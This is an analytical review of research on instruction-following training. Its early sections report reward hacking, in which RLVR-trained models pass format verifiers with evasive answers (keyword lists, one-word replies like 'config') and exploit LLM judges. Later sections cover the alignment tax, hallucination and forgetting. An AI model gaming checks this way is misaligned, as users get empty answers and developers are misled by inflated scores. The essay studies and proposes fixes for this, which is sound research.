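This loophole has existed since IFEval came out in 2023, when a single letter could pass the checks for a story. It matters more if models have learned to use it. The DeepSeek example doesn't show how often that happens, or why a model capable of an answer that scores 9.33 stopped at five numbers. One possible cause is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which can reward a model only for passing verifiers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward without doing what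 the reward was meant to encourage.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Olmo 3 is useful for studying this question because its developers released checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints, each with one from after DPO and one from after RLVR. In all three pairs, the RLVR checkpoint satisfied more constraints but answered the requests less well.

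The scores that Ettinger and colleagues published for their own models show a similar pattern. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for answer length.

| Model | IFBench, after DPO | IFBench, after RLVR | AlpacaEval, after DPO | AlpacaEval, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 28.3% | 41.6% | 50.6% | 52.1% |
| Think 32B | 34.4% | 47.6% | 78.6% | 74.2% |
| Think 32B, longer RLVR | 34.4% | 68.1% | 78.6% | 69.1% |
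| Instruct 7B | 29.3% | 32.3% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Instruct 32B | 36.3% | 39.7% | 69.7% | 59.8% |

IFBench scores rose in every row, and AlpacaEval scores fell in all but one. Repeated AlpacaEval runs vary with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the small changes for the 7B models may be noise, but a ten-point fall is too large to be. The two Think 32B rows come from a single run, which the team extended from 750 steps to 2,300. The extra training raised the IFBench score by 20 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by another five.

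AlpacaEval's prompts are ordinary requests with no verifiers, so these drops suggest that the damage can spread beyond constrained prompts. But constraint training may not be the cause, because fewer than a third of the prompts in this RLVR stage had constraints. The rest covered mathematics, code and general chat.

Ettinger and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause with a 7-billion-parameter SFT model. Training it on constraint prompts alone raised its IFEval score but lowered its AlpacaEval score. Training it on the full mixture, in which an LLM judge scored the chat responses, gave a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high.

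### Training on verifiers alone

Yoon and colleagues then trained five model configurations with verifiers as the only reward: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO. They used 95,373 prompts released by Pyatkin and colleagues, each with one to five constraints from IFEval and IFTrain.

On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

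One IFBench prompt asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. Before training, a model wrote four definitions but left out the markers, so it failed the check despite a quality score of 5. After training, it wrote the markers followed by the four words it was supposed to define, which passed the check but got a quality score of 1.

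Responses that had failed before training and passed afterwards lost 2.05 points of quality on average. The loss was largest for constraints on word choice, which the models had initially satisfied least often. Compliance with those constraints also improved the most, and the responses became much shorter.

Pyatkin and colleagues had seen the same trade-off in 2025, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In their most extreme example, a user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The constraints require at least 972 words, four keywords, five uses of the word "interview" and six highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the keywords and "interview" in bold and never mentioned flowers or prices.

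### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the request, $y$ a response, and $c$ the condition that the response meets the constraint. The probability that a model should give to $y$, once it knows about the constraint, is

$$P(y \mid x, c) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\; P(c \mid x, y)}{P(c \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. The first remaining factor, $P(c \mid x, y)$, is the probability that the response meets the constraint, which is 1 if the verifier passes it and 0 if not. The second, $P(y \mid x)$, is the probability that the model would write that response to the same request without the constraint.

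A sensible way to follow an instruction is to consider everything one might normally write in answer to the request and discard whatever breaks the constraint. Suppose the model would normally be 10,000 times as likely to write a particular list of musical definitions as a bare list of names. If both use the right markers, both pass, and by Bayes' rule the definitions are still 10,000 times as likely.

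The verifier's reward includes $P(c \mid x, y)$ but not $P(y \mid x)$, so the two lists get the same reward. Training may even favour the bare list, since a short response usually has fewer chances to break a rule, such as a limit on how often a word can appear.

Most recipes include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference copy and so pulls the model back towards its old behaviour. Yoon and colleagues used a weak penalty, then strengthened it on Qwen3-1.7B. At 50 times the original strength, response quality recovered fully to 3.98, but only because the penalty prevented nearly all of the learning. Constraint satisfaction was just 23.00%, compared with 22.22% before training.

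A similar problem occurs outside instruction following. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR tended to list the answer for each train instead, which satisfied a verifier that checked only whether the answers were correct.

### CALIF and its two bounds

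The obvious fix is to add the missing factor to the reward. Yoon and colleagues measure it as the average log-probability per token that the original model assigns to the response, given only the request. This measure, $\ell(y; x)$, is the negative of the per-token SFT loss, and it drops sharply for evasive responses. When asked to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, Qwen3-1.7B originally wrote a response that averaged −1.25, or a typical probability of about 0.29 per token. After training on verifiers, it wrote one sentence about objects near the speed of light and a second stating that every sentence ends with an emoji. That response averaged −5.05, or about 0.006 per token.

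But when the team rewarded high likelihood directly, the model learned to exploit that reward too by repeating itself, since repetitive text is very predictable. Responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677. Likelihood rose well above its original level, but response quality fell to 1.91, lower than with verifiers alone.

Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards a response for being about as likely as a normal one. Before training starts, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without. The likelihood of the constrained answer, measured given the request alone, sets a lower bound $L$. The likelihood of the unconstrained answer sets an upper bound $U$. During training, the reward for a response with verifier reward $v$ is

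$$r = \begin{cases} v + 0.1 & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and } L \le \ell(y; x) \le U \\ v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The lower bound withholds the bonus from responses that barely address the request, and the upper bound withholds it from repetitive ones. Removing either bound shows what it does. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
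|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifiers only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Direct reward for likelihood | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five configurations, CALIF reached 34.64% constraint satisfaction and kept response quality at about its original level (4.59, compared with 4.51). But it gained less than half as much constraint satisfaction as training on verifiers alone, so a developer who compared the models by IFBench score would still choose the ones that had learned to evade the request.

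On benchmarks with rubrics, CALIF does better than training on verifiers alone. Yoon and colleagues tested all five configurations on three of these benchmarks, including AdvancedIF, making 45 comparisons with the original models. CALIF improved 40 of the 45 scores, while training on verifiers alone improved 14. For Tülu 3, training on verifiers alone raised the format score from 51.4% to 55.4% but lowered the score for usefulness and factual accuracy from 58.9% to 50.0%. With CALIF, these scores were 55.1% and 58.6%.

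### Adding a judge to the reward

A developer could instead have another model assess quality during training, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with a reward model. If a response met at least one constraint, it earned an extra point when the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
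| Then verifiers only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Then verifiers and reward model | 86.1% | 30.0% | 31.6% |

The reward model restored most of the lost quality but erased most of the gain on IFBench. CALIF involves the same kind of tradeoff.

Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with an LLM judge in the reward, on two of their five configurations. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave higher response quality than training with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23 for Tülu 3) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89% against 29.78%). The higher quality scores are to be expected, because the judge in training used the same grading prompt as the judge in the final test. CALIF takes less compute to run because it needs no second model.

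He and colleagues' model learned to praise its own answers, and other models have also exploited LLM judges used to compute the reward. *Precision over Diversity* (2026) reports that LLM judges miss many responses that break a constraint, and that models learn to exploit this. In that study, models trained only on constraints that a program can check did better than models trained on a mixture that included judged ones. Even an accurate judge may have an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes cases in which strong rubric-based graders preferred responses that judges without a rubric rated worse overall.

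### Was a better answer possible?

Some constraints make a good answer hard to write. A tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice is bound to be strange, and a judge who sees the request for a recipe but not the constraint will mark it down for oddities the constraint caused. If most of the fall in quality came from such prompts, the judges would be penalising models for doing what users asked.

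Yoon and colleagues looked at prompts on which a model met the constraint both before and after training on verifiers. Quality still fell by 1.26 points on average. For many of these prompts, the constraint can't explain the drop, because the same model had already met it with a better answer. In one case, a user asked what a piece of Python code does and required that no word in the answer appear more than five times. The original model explained the code in three sentences, passed, and scored 7 for quality. The trained model answered "config", which also passed, and scored 1.

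Pyatkin and colleagues manually checked IFBench's prompts, which rules out constraints that flatly contradict the request but not ones that make a good answer difficult.

Further evidence comes from models with no special training on verifiers. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 40 requests for explanations or advice and added simple bans, such as not using commas or the word "the". The models usually obeyed, but GPT-4o rated their answers 17% to 48% less comprehensive. In a smaller sample, the constrained answers from three of the models contained half of the factual claims in the unconstrained ones.

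The researchers then let those three models answer freely and rewrite the result to fit the ban. Llama's answers kept 96% of their original length, compared with 49% when it had to obey the ban from the start. Mistral's kept 91% instead of 52%, and Qwen's 59% instead of 13%. So the models could write fuller answers under the ban than they did when answering directly. Without commas, Qwen's answers kept only 40% of their length even after rewriting, so part of its loss may be a real limit on its ability. Length is only a rough guide to quality, and these were mostly small models from 2024 and 2025.

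The objection is stronger for prompts that a model passed only after training. CALIF's newly passing responses lost 0.28 points of quality, against 2.05 for verifiers alone. Most of the loss therefore seems avoidable, but CALIF also satisfied fewer constraints, and the ones it missed may be those that make a good answer difficult. Some of the overall fall from 4.51 to 2.96 is probably unavoidable, and measuring how much would require knowing the best possible answer to each prompt.

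### Can the judges be trusted?

Three judges rated the frontier models' responses, but only GPT-5.6 Sol rated the responses from the training runs, and no people did. The judge-checked benchmarks showed that changing the judge can shift scores noticeably.

Yoon and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the scoring method. They had GPT-5.6 Sol compare pairs of responses, one from a model trained with CALIF and one from a model trained on verifiers alone, and repeated each comparison with the order reversed. CALIF won 1,065 comparisons, tied 213 and lost 222. Reversing the order controls for any preference for the response shown first, but not for other biases of the single judge.

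A bias toward long answers can't fully explain LLM judges' quality scores, because the longest responses in the Qwen3-1.7B experiment, at 1,677 tokens, received the lowest score. Such a bias is a common worry because it would count against models that had learned to be brief. But even without a judge, it is clear that "config" doesn't explain a piece of code.

The best evidence from human readers comes from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, who had ten people with scientific or technical training compare 960 pairs of answers without knowing which had been written under a constraint. Their ratings of comprehensiveness were lower for the constrained answers, by 17.4% for Mistral, 27.0% for Llama and 46.9% for Qwen. GPT-4o's ratings fell by 17.4%, 25.9% and 48.1%. The human readers marked the constrained answers down 1.5 to 2.3 times as much for information as for readability and wordiness,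 so they were reacting mainly to missing content.

The large losses in Yoon and colleagues' experiments are therefore probably real, although the judge and the models were different. The evidence is weaker for small differences. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found a 3.5% loss of quality when a judge rated Llama's answers one at a time, but a 23.4% loss of comprehensiveness in side-by-side comparison. A judge that sees only one answer may not detect what it leaves out.

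Yoon and colleagues' main quality scores also come from rating responses one at a time. This probably did not exaggerate the damage from training on verifiers alone. The claim that CALIF avoids any damage is less secure, because it depends on a small difference between two such scores, 4.59 and 4.51. The side-by-side test compared CALIF with training on verifiers alone, not with the original models. The gains on rubric-based benchmarks are encouraging, but a blind test in which people compare CALIF's responses with the original model's would be more direct.

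## What happens to other abilities as the instruction-following score rises?

A model that answers "config" when someone asks what a piece of code does may still understand the code. But training can also weaken what a model knows or can work out. Developers call this a regression, a decline in an ability the model had before a stage of training. The worry that high instruction-following scores come with regressions combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

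| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| High scores cause losses | Other abilities fall whenever the score rises, whatever training raised it |
| The training that raises scores also causes losses | A model does worse on other tests after the training than before, and comparable training without the constraints doesn't have this effect |
| A score at its ceiling cannot reveal losses | Models with nearly the same high score differ widely in other abilities |

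The claim that high instruction-following scores cause losses in other abilities makes sense only if abilities compete, since a score is only a measurement. For example, a model of fixed size might have to get worse at something else to get better at obeying constraints. One clear exception would show that this isn't a general rule.

### Two ways to train one checkpoint

Pyatkin and colleagues tested their models on general benchmarks as well as on following constraints. BBH, in the last column, is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

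| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 72.8 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 65.9 | 69.7 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| After DPO and constraint training | 92.2 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base after constraint training | 87.8 | 1.1 | 15.3 | 59.4 | 26.0 |

Constraint training (RLVR with verifiers as the only reward) raised the DPO checkpoint's IFEval score by 11.1 points. AlpacaEval fell by 12.2 points, MMLU by 2.3 and GSM8K by 1.1, while BBH barely changed. Pyatkin and colleagues write that the training "slightly harms" results such as AlpacaEval and leaves scores on the other three benchmarks comparable.

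The model's AlpacaEval score fell by over a third, which is more than "slightly" and about ten times the standard deviation between repeated runs. The loss on MMLU is small but probably real, because chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 1.1 points on a test with about 14,000 questions. GSM8K has only 1,319 questions, so a fall of 1.1 points there is well within the noise. The AlpacaEval loss is weak evidence of lost knowledge or reasoning, because it also fits the fall in response quality that Yoon and colleagues found after training on verifiers alone.

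In the step from SFT to DPO, by contrast, most other scores rose along with IFEval. IFEval rose by 8.3 points, AlpacaEval by 21.1, GSM8K by 8.1 and MMLU by 2.8, and only BBH fell, by one point. A large rise in IFEval therefore does not always lower other scores.

Like the constraint training, Tülu 3's ordinary final stage applied RLVR to the DPO checkpoint, but it rewarded correct mathematics as well as constraints. IFEval rose by only 1.3 points, GSM8K by 3.3 and AlpacaEval by 1.0, while MMLU fell by 0.5. RLVR therefore doesn't have to lower AlpacaEval scores, although the two runs differed in data and settings as well as in rewards. The constraint-trained model scored 4.4 points lower on GSM8K than the finished Tülu 3, mostly because it missed the ordinary stage's gain, which a before-and-after test of the constraint training would not show.

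The very low scores in the Qwen row aren't evidence that the model lost abilities. It went into constraint training as a base model, with no SFT or DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues couldn't score it beforehand because it had no chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. It may have scored low because it never learned to answer ordinary requests in the expected form. A fair test would put the same base model through normal post-training twice, once with constraint training and once without.

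### Constraint training with little cost to reasoning

Chang and colleagues also tested *Rufus-Air* before and after its instruction-following stage and concluded that the stage "does not cost reasoning ability". Their results include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

| | IFEval | IFBench | MultiChallenge | AdvancedIF | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
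| Before | 90.5 | 63.8 | 31.1 | 45.5 | 67.9 | 87.6 |
| After | 94.5 | 77.8 | 55.8 | 62.9 | 71.1 | 86.4 |

The last two columns rule out a collapse in reasoning but not a small loss. GPQA rises by about six questions out of 198, and AIME falls by less than one problem out of 30. When the team re-ran AIME on an unchanged checkpoint, the score moved by 4.6 points, which is more than that fall.

Chang and colleagues published no measure of open-ended answer quality for this stage, though this was the ability that declined most in Tülu 3. Responses shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600 during training, which Chang's team attributes to the model learning that padding can break a constraint. That is plausible, but in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, shorter responses coincided with lower quality.

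If *Rufus-Air* did avoid that loss, its rewards may be part of the reason. Nearly half of its training prompts were conversations graded partly by an LLM judge. The stage was also short, at 90 steps compared with about 2,000 in Pyatkin and colleagues' runs, and the model was more than ten times as large as theirs.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that the training data matter. In their benchmark, a model writes a document from an outline, with constraints on particular sections, and is checked on the main task as well as the constraints. They found that training on a matching dataset was much less prone to reward hacking than training on IFTrain.

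*MDP-GRPO* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on prompts with several constraints, using models of 2 and 3 billion parameters. The best versions kept about the same scores on MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. Like the *Rufus-Air* results, these scores do not measure performance on open-ended answers.

### The alignment tax

Developers noticed regressions of this kind before anyone used verifiers as rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with SFT and then RLHF. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading), HellaSwag (common-sense sentence completion) and French-to-English translation.

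The paper calls this an "alignment tax", meaning the loss of other abilities that comes with making a model behave as people want. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a large loss would give people a reason to use more capable models without this training.

Mixing more pretraining into the reinforcement learning reduced the regressions on every dataset. Each reinforcement learning update was paired with one that made ordinary pretraining text more probable. This lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, but scores on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD still lagged behind GPT-3's. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP or SQuAD.

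This tax can't have come from training on exact constraints, because InstructGPT learned from human demonstrations and preferences. The paper lists prompts with several explicit constraints among the model's weaknesses. The training also made the model less likely to make up information on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. InstructGPT did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

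Recent studies still find an alignment tax. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a full set of helpfulness preferences raised its alignment score by 3.76 points and lowered its average on five other benchmarks by 5.35 points. One of the five was IFEval, so instruction following was among the abilities at risk in that study. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a severe tax on GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA after ordinary SFT, and a smaller one when training limits how far each update can move the model.

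### New facts and hallucination

The facts in SFT examples can also damage a model's knowledge. An example of summarising the life of Raymond III in 300 words without commas also contains names and dates, some of which the model may never have learned in pretraining. Researchers had long suspected that examples containing unfamiliar facts teach a model to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact.

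In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation. They first asked the base version of PaLM 2 S each question many times, with varying worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that weren't in the training data.

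The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about facts it already knew. At the best stopping point, after five to ten epochs, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 epochs it had learned everything in the training data, and the unknown examples had become harmful. A simple formula fits the results well:

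$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. Suppose half the examples are unknown. A model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown ones too, it should score 36.4%.

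The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On facts the original model had reliably known, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained for just as long on well-known facts lost only half a percentage point overall, so the length of training alone didn't cause the drop.

Later work has found ways to prevent most of this damage. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. When Qwen2.5-1.5B learned new facts, its accuracy on familiar facts outside the training data fell by about 15 points from its peak. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, reduced the loss to about 2 points. The model still learned the new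 facts almost as well.

The forgetting seems to happen because new facts interfere with old facts that the model represents in a similar way. In tests, the model could learn a million facts about entities with random codes for names and forget almost nothing. When the invented names resembled real ones, forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts. If the model were simply running out of room, any large set of new facts should have caused forgetting.

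*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports similar results. In its experiments, models hallucinated more when everything in one category of knowledge was new, and this had a larger effect than the overall share of new facts. The errors also spread to other tasks with similar wording.

Kaplan and colleagues' last experiment is the closest to real instruction tuning. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset in which facts appear only incidentally.

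| Training | AlpacaEval | Accuracy on familiar facts | Change from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 |

The 7.4-point loss is measured from 86.9%, the highest accuracy any run reached. Compared with its own starting point, the model lost only 2.6 points. The team also measured AlpacaEval after four epochs but factual accuracy at the end of training, so a developer who stopped at four epochs might have seen a smaller loss. Still, AlpacaEval rose by nearly 12 points with ordinary SFT and by slightly more with self-distillation, so the model didn't have to forget facts to give better responses.

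### Choosing examples that leave MMLU alone

An alternative to self-distillation is to choose the training examples more carefully. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) selects instruction data that should improve one ability while limiting changes to another. Its instruction-following experiment used 5% of 100,000 examples from FLAN, a public instruction collection, chosen to raise OLMo-2-7B's IFEval score while protecting its MMLU score.

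The method starts by working out the best small change to the model's parameters, $\Delta$:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; -g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta \le \rho, \quad \lVert\Delta\rVert \le \epsilon$$

The vector $g$ is the direction in which the loss on a few IFEval examples rises fastest, so $-g^\top\Delta$ estimates how much the change $\Delta$ would reduce that loss. The matrix $F$ describes how strongly the model's predictions on MMLU questions respond to a change in each direction. The number $\rho$ caps the total effect on those predictions, and $\epsilon$ caps the size of the change.

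When both limits apply, the best change is proportional to $-(F + \alpha I)^{-1} g$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the two limits. Suppose two directions would help IFEval equally, but one disturbs MMLU 25 times as much. If $F$ is 25 in that direction and 1 in the other, and $\alpha = 1$, the formula divides the first component of $g$ by 26 and the second by 2, so the model moves 13 times as far in the direction that disturbs MMLU less. The software then searches for a set of examples whose combined effect approximates this change.

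The team compared *SAFE-DRIFT* with random selection and three existing methods. LESS chooses the examples whose effects best match the target, DSIR matches word patterns, and Prismatic Synthesis is designed for variety. The table shows changes from the base model, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations.

| Selection method | IFEval, prompt-level | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +3.5 ± 2.4 | −0.8 ± 1.4 |
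| DSIR | −0.4 ± 0.7 | −0.7 ± 0.9 |
| LESS | +2.2 ± 1.5 | +0.5 ± 0.8 |
| Prismatic Synthesis | +3.3 ± 1.1 | −0.5 ± 2.8 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +4.1 ± 2.1 | +0.5 ± 0.4 |

*SAFE-DRIFT* has the best averages, but only by tiny margins. The team used only 200 MMLU questions, so *SAFE-DRIFT*'s gain of 0.5 points is one question, and random selection's loss is fewer than two. LESS, which does nothing to protect MMLU performance, also gained half a point. On IFEval, *SAFE-DRIFT* beat random selection by about three prompts out of 491. The experiment shows that IFEval can rise by about four points without a large loss on MMLU. But random selection caused no clear loss either, so the results aren't evidence that *SAFE-DRIFT* prevented one.

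Even a clear drop in a model's MMLU score wouldn't prove that it had lost knowledge. Jung and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model may have the knowledge to answer correctly but fail to reply with just A, B, C or D. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters avoids most of this problem.

Their medical experiment gives a better idea of when a trade-off is hard to avoid. The goal was to improve answers to medical exam questions while preserving scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and BBQ, a test of social bias. *SAFE-DRIFT* lost 3.8 points on TruthfulQA, while the other methods lost between 6.2 and 8.3. But it also gained only 1.5 points on the medical questions, while the others gained between 2.1 and 3.9.

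Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the target and protected abilities overlap. In the medical data, 77% of the candidate examples seemed to help partly through changes that also affect the protected tests. The figure was 26% in the IFEval experiment and 8% in a third experiment, on emotional support conversations, where every method raised GSM8K scores by at least six points without training on mathematics. Careful selection can therefore avoid much of the trade-off when the overlap is small, but it mostly exchanges one loss for another when the overlap is large.

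The method protects only the abilities its reference questions cover, so protecting MMLU scores wouldn't necessarily have preserved the response quality that Tülu 3 lost. Jung and colleagues also warn that their calculation assumes small changes to the model and may not hold for reinforcement learning.

### Similar scores, different abilities

Chang and colleagues compared open models of similar size and found that a model's IFEval score is a poor guide to its other abilities. LiveCodeBench tests models on programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests them on repairs to real software.

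| Model | IFEval | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | 95.4 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.4 | 86.6 | 78.9 | 72.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 88.9 | 80.1 | 82.7 | 62.4 |
| Solar-Open | 88.0 | 66.2 | 56.5 | 15.4 |

GPT-OSS and Solar-Open are less than a point apart on IFEval but 47 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. Rufus-Air and Qwen3.5 both score closer to the IFEval maximum, where Rufus-Air leads by two points, but it trails by 11 on GPQA. Different teams measured some of these scores in different ways, but that can't account for gaps this large. There is also no sign that models with higher IFEval scores know less. Across the nine models with both scores, the correlation between IFEval and GPQA is about +0.4, though with so few models that could be chance.

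IFEval can't detect lost knowledge at any score, because its verifiers don't check facts. It could still detect a serious loss of constraint-following in a model that scores 95%, since the score has plenty of room to fall. As scores approach 100%, they also become a poor guide to other kinds of instruction following. Between the end of its instruction-following stage and the end of training, Rufus-Air gained 0.9 points on IFEval and 10 on MultiChallenge.

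A score at its ceiling therefore cannot show losses in any ability that the verifiers don't test. The training that raises the score, rather than the high score itself, causes losses in some cases, depending on what the reward leaves out, which facts the examples contain and how long the training runs.

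## Why can training for another skill lower the instruction-following score?

A company that fine-tunes a model on mathematics or programming usually wants it to keep following word limits and format rules, but often the model gets worse at this. Researchers call this decline forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting. In the cases covered here, training on another skill lowers the instruction-following score, rather than raising it at the expense of other abilities.

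### Right answers in the wrong format

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared each of 19 fine-tuned models with its version before SFT. Eight were fine-tuned for mathematics, eight for programming, and three for estimating the nutrients in a meal. SFT lowered their general capability scores by 33.2 points on average.

That average covers 11 results, some of which measure reading comprehension or planning. It would be only 23.7 without two results from the nutrition models, both falls of over 75 points. One nutrition model replied to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate.

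The clearest evidence that training on mathematics can weaken instruction following comes from MathIF, a benchmark that adds constraints to mathematics problems and scores correctness and compliance with the constraints separately. After supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, correctness rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the share of responses that met every constraint fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. In one case, the fine-tuned model solved the problem but used a capital R, although the prompt required lower case throughout.

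The proposed remedy, SFT-as-context, uses both models and needs no further training of either. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The parent then receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The parent writes the final response.

| Test | Parent | After SFT | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics models** | | | |
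| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| MathIF, correct answer | 40.6 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MathIF, every constraint met | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| **Programming models** | | | |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |

The method kept most of the new skill and of the original instruction-following ability. The separate MathIF scores don't show how often a single response was correct and also followed the instructions. If correctness and instruction following were independent, about 29% of responses would achieve both, compared with 20% for the parent model and 14% after SFT.

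A second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. In the nutrition experiment, giving the parent model its own first answer didn't improve its nutrient estimates in English. In other languages, doing so reduced the average error from 85.6 to 77.4, but SFT-as-context reduced it to 63.6. A fine-tuned model given its own first answer still almost never replied in the user's language.

SFT-as-context relies on the parent model, which never lost its ability to follow instructions, and leaves the forgetting in the fine-tuned model unrepaired. Every answer also requires two models. The remaining gap on MathIF came mostly from a 7-billion-parameter parent that often returned only a boxed answer, without the words or sections the prompt required. The average gap was 7.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter models and 1.8 points for the 32-billion-parameter models.

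### When the answers get shorter

A model can also lose points on IFEval because it has started to write less. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on three subjects that were mostly new to them: facts about invented authors, university chemistry, and Galician, a language with little pretraining text. The table shows how many points each score changed from the original model's. HellaSwag and MMLU are multiple-choice tests.

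| Model and subject | IFEval | MMLU | HellaSwag | IFEval with FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, invented authors | −9.4 | −19.6 | −7.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, invented authors | −21.7 | −3.6 | −10.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | −17.6 | −17.3 | −11.2 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | −23.3 | −5.2 | −10.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Galician | −25.1 | −10.4 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Galician | −16.7 | −4.2 | −12.2 | 0.0 |

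IFEval scores fell the most in five of the six cases. They dropped by 19 points on average, compared with about 10 for each of the other two tests. The last row deserves less weight. Every IFEval change the team reports for Llama on Galician, whatever the training method, is a multiple of about 4.2 points, which suggests they scored only a few dozen prompts.

Prashant and colleagues suggest shorter output as one possible reason for the large falls in score. After Qwen3-4B learned about the invented authors, its average IFEval response shrank from 1,720.6 characters to 572.4. That is roughly 100 words, which is too short if the prompt asks for a summary of at least 300 words. Shorter output wouldn't lower the score on a multiple-choice test, because the model only has to pick an option.

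The model has still broken the constraint, so the lower IFEval score is correct. But it doesn't show that the model can no longer write 300 words. The model may have learned to answer briefly from thousands of short questions about authors. Before inferring a loss of ability, a developer should compare response lengths and sort the failures by constraint type. Failures on minimum lengths and numbers of sections suggest that short responses are the cause. New failures to avoid commas or capitals suggest a different cause, because those constraints are easier to meet in a short response.

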